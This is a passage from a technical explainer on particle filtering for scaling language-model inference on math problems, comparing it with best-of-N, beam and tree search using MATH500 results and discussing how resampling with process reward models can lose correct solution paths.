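Each path gets only one continuation at a time, so the generator writes about as much text as it would for N independent solutions. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with a budget of 64 solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier.

| Generator | One solution | Best-of-N | Diverse Verifier Tree Search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
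| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

Particle filtering beat best-of-N by 13 to 16 points with the general-purpose Llama models and by 3 to 4 points with the mathematical Qwen models. Puri and colleagues also report that particle filtering matched the tree search with a sixteenth to a quarter of the budget.

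They did not test ordinary beam search, but Giannone, Xu and colleagues did in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025). They used two Qwen generators and 128 problems from each of four sets, including GSM8K and MATH500. Particle filtering was more accurate than beam search in four of the eight comparisons, less accurate in three and equal in one, so it showed no clear advantage.

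Random draws can also lead to a wrong answer when the verifier is misleading. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), which tests a related sampling method, describes a question where a plain majority vote was right but the verifier pulled the samples towards a wrong answer.

### Why resampling can still lose a path

Particle filtering never erases a step. Each round extends only the paths drawn in the previous one, so a path that isn't drawn is lost, as in beam search. If a path has a share $w$ of the total weight, all N independent draws miss it with probability $(1-w)^N$. With 64 paths, one with an average share disappears 36% of the time in one round, and one with twice the average share 13% of the time. Giannone and colleagues use systematic resampling, which draws more evenly and always keeps a path with at least an average share, but a valid path that the PRM underrates can still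 disappear.

They found that PRMs often give overconfident scores to early steps, so a few paths are drawn most of the time. Their remedy makes the odds of drawing each path more equal during the first half of the search whenever the weights become too concentrated. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised average accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 19.8% to 25.1%, but accuracy on the 2024 exam went from 21.6% to 21.0%. They acknowledge that the remedy can't correct a PRM that is consistently wrong.

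Puri and colleagues ran the search several times, carrying one finished solution from each run into the next. Each run generates new openings, so an idea lost in one can reappear in another. At equal budgets, this did not perform markedly better than a single larger run. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds random changes to the paths after resampling to restore some of the lost variety.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote the VGB paper, compare the two approaches theoretically in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*. Particle filtering can extend all its paths in parallel, so its running time grows in proportion to $H$, whereas VGB's grows at least as fast as $H^2$. But they prove that any particle method that chooses its paths without using later scores needs more paths as solutions get longer, even if every score is within a constant factor of the truth.

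Golowich and colleagues also ran particle filtering 100 times on each MATH500 problem. On most problems it was at least as accurate as best-of-N when both used 32 solutions. They then made the PRM's scores more or less extreme on ten of the problems. The theory predicts better results when the scores are closer to the true chances of success, but accuracy often rose as the scores moved further away. They suspect that extreme scores remove wrong paths more effectively, even though they also remove some correct ones. VGB's guarantees likewise concern how closely a search matches the intended distribution, so they may be a poor guide to how many MATH problems VGB would solve.
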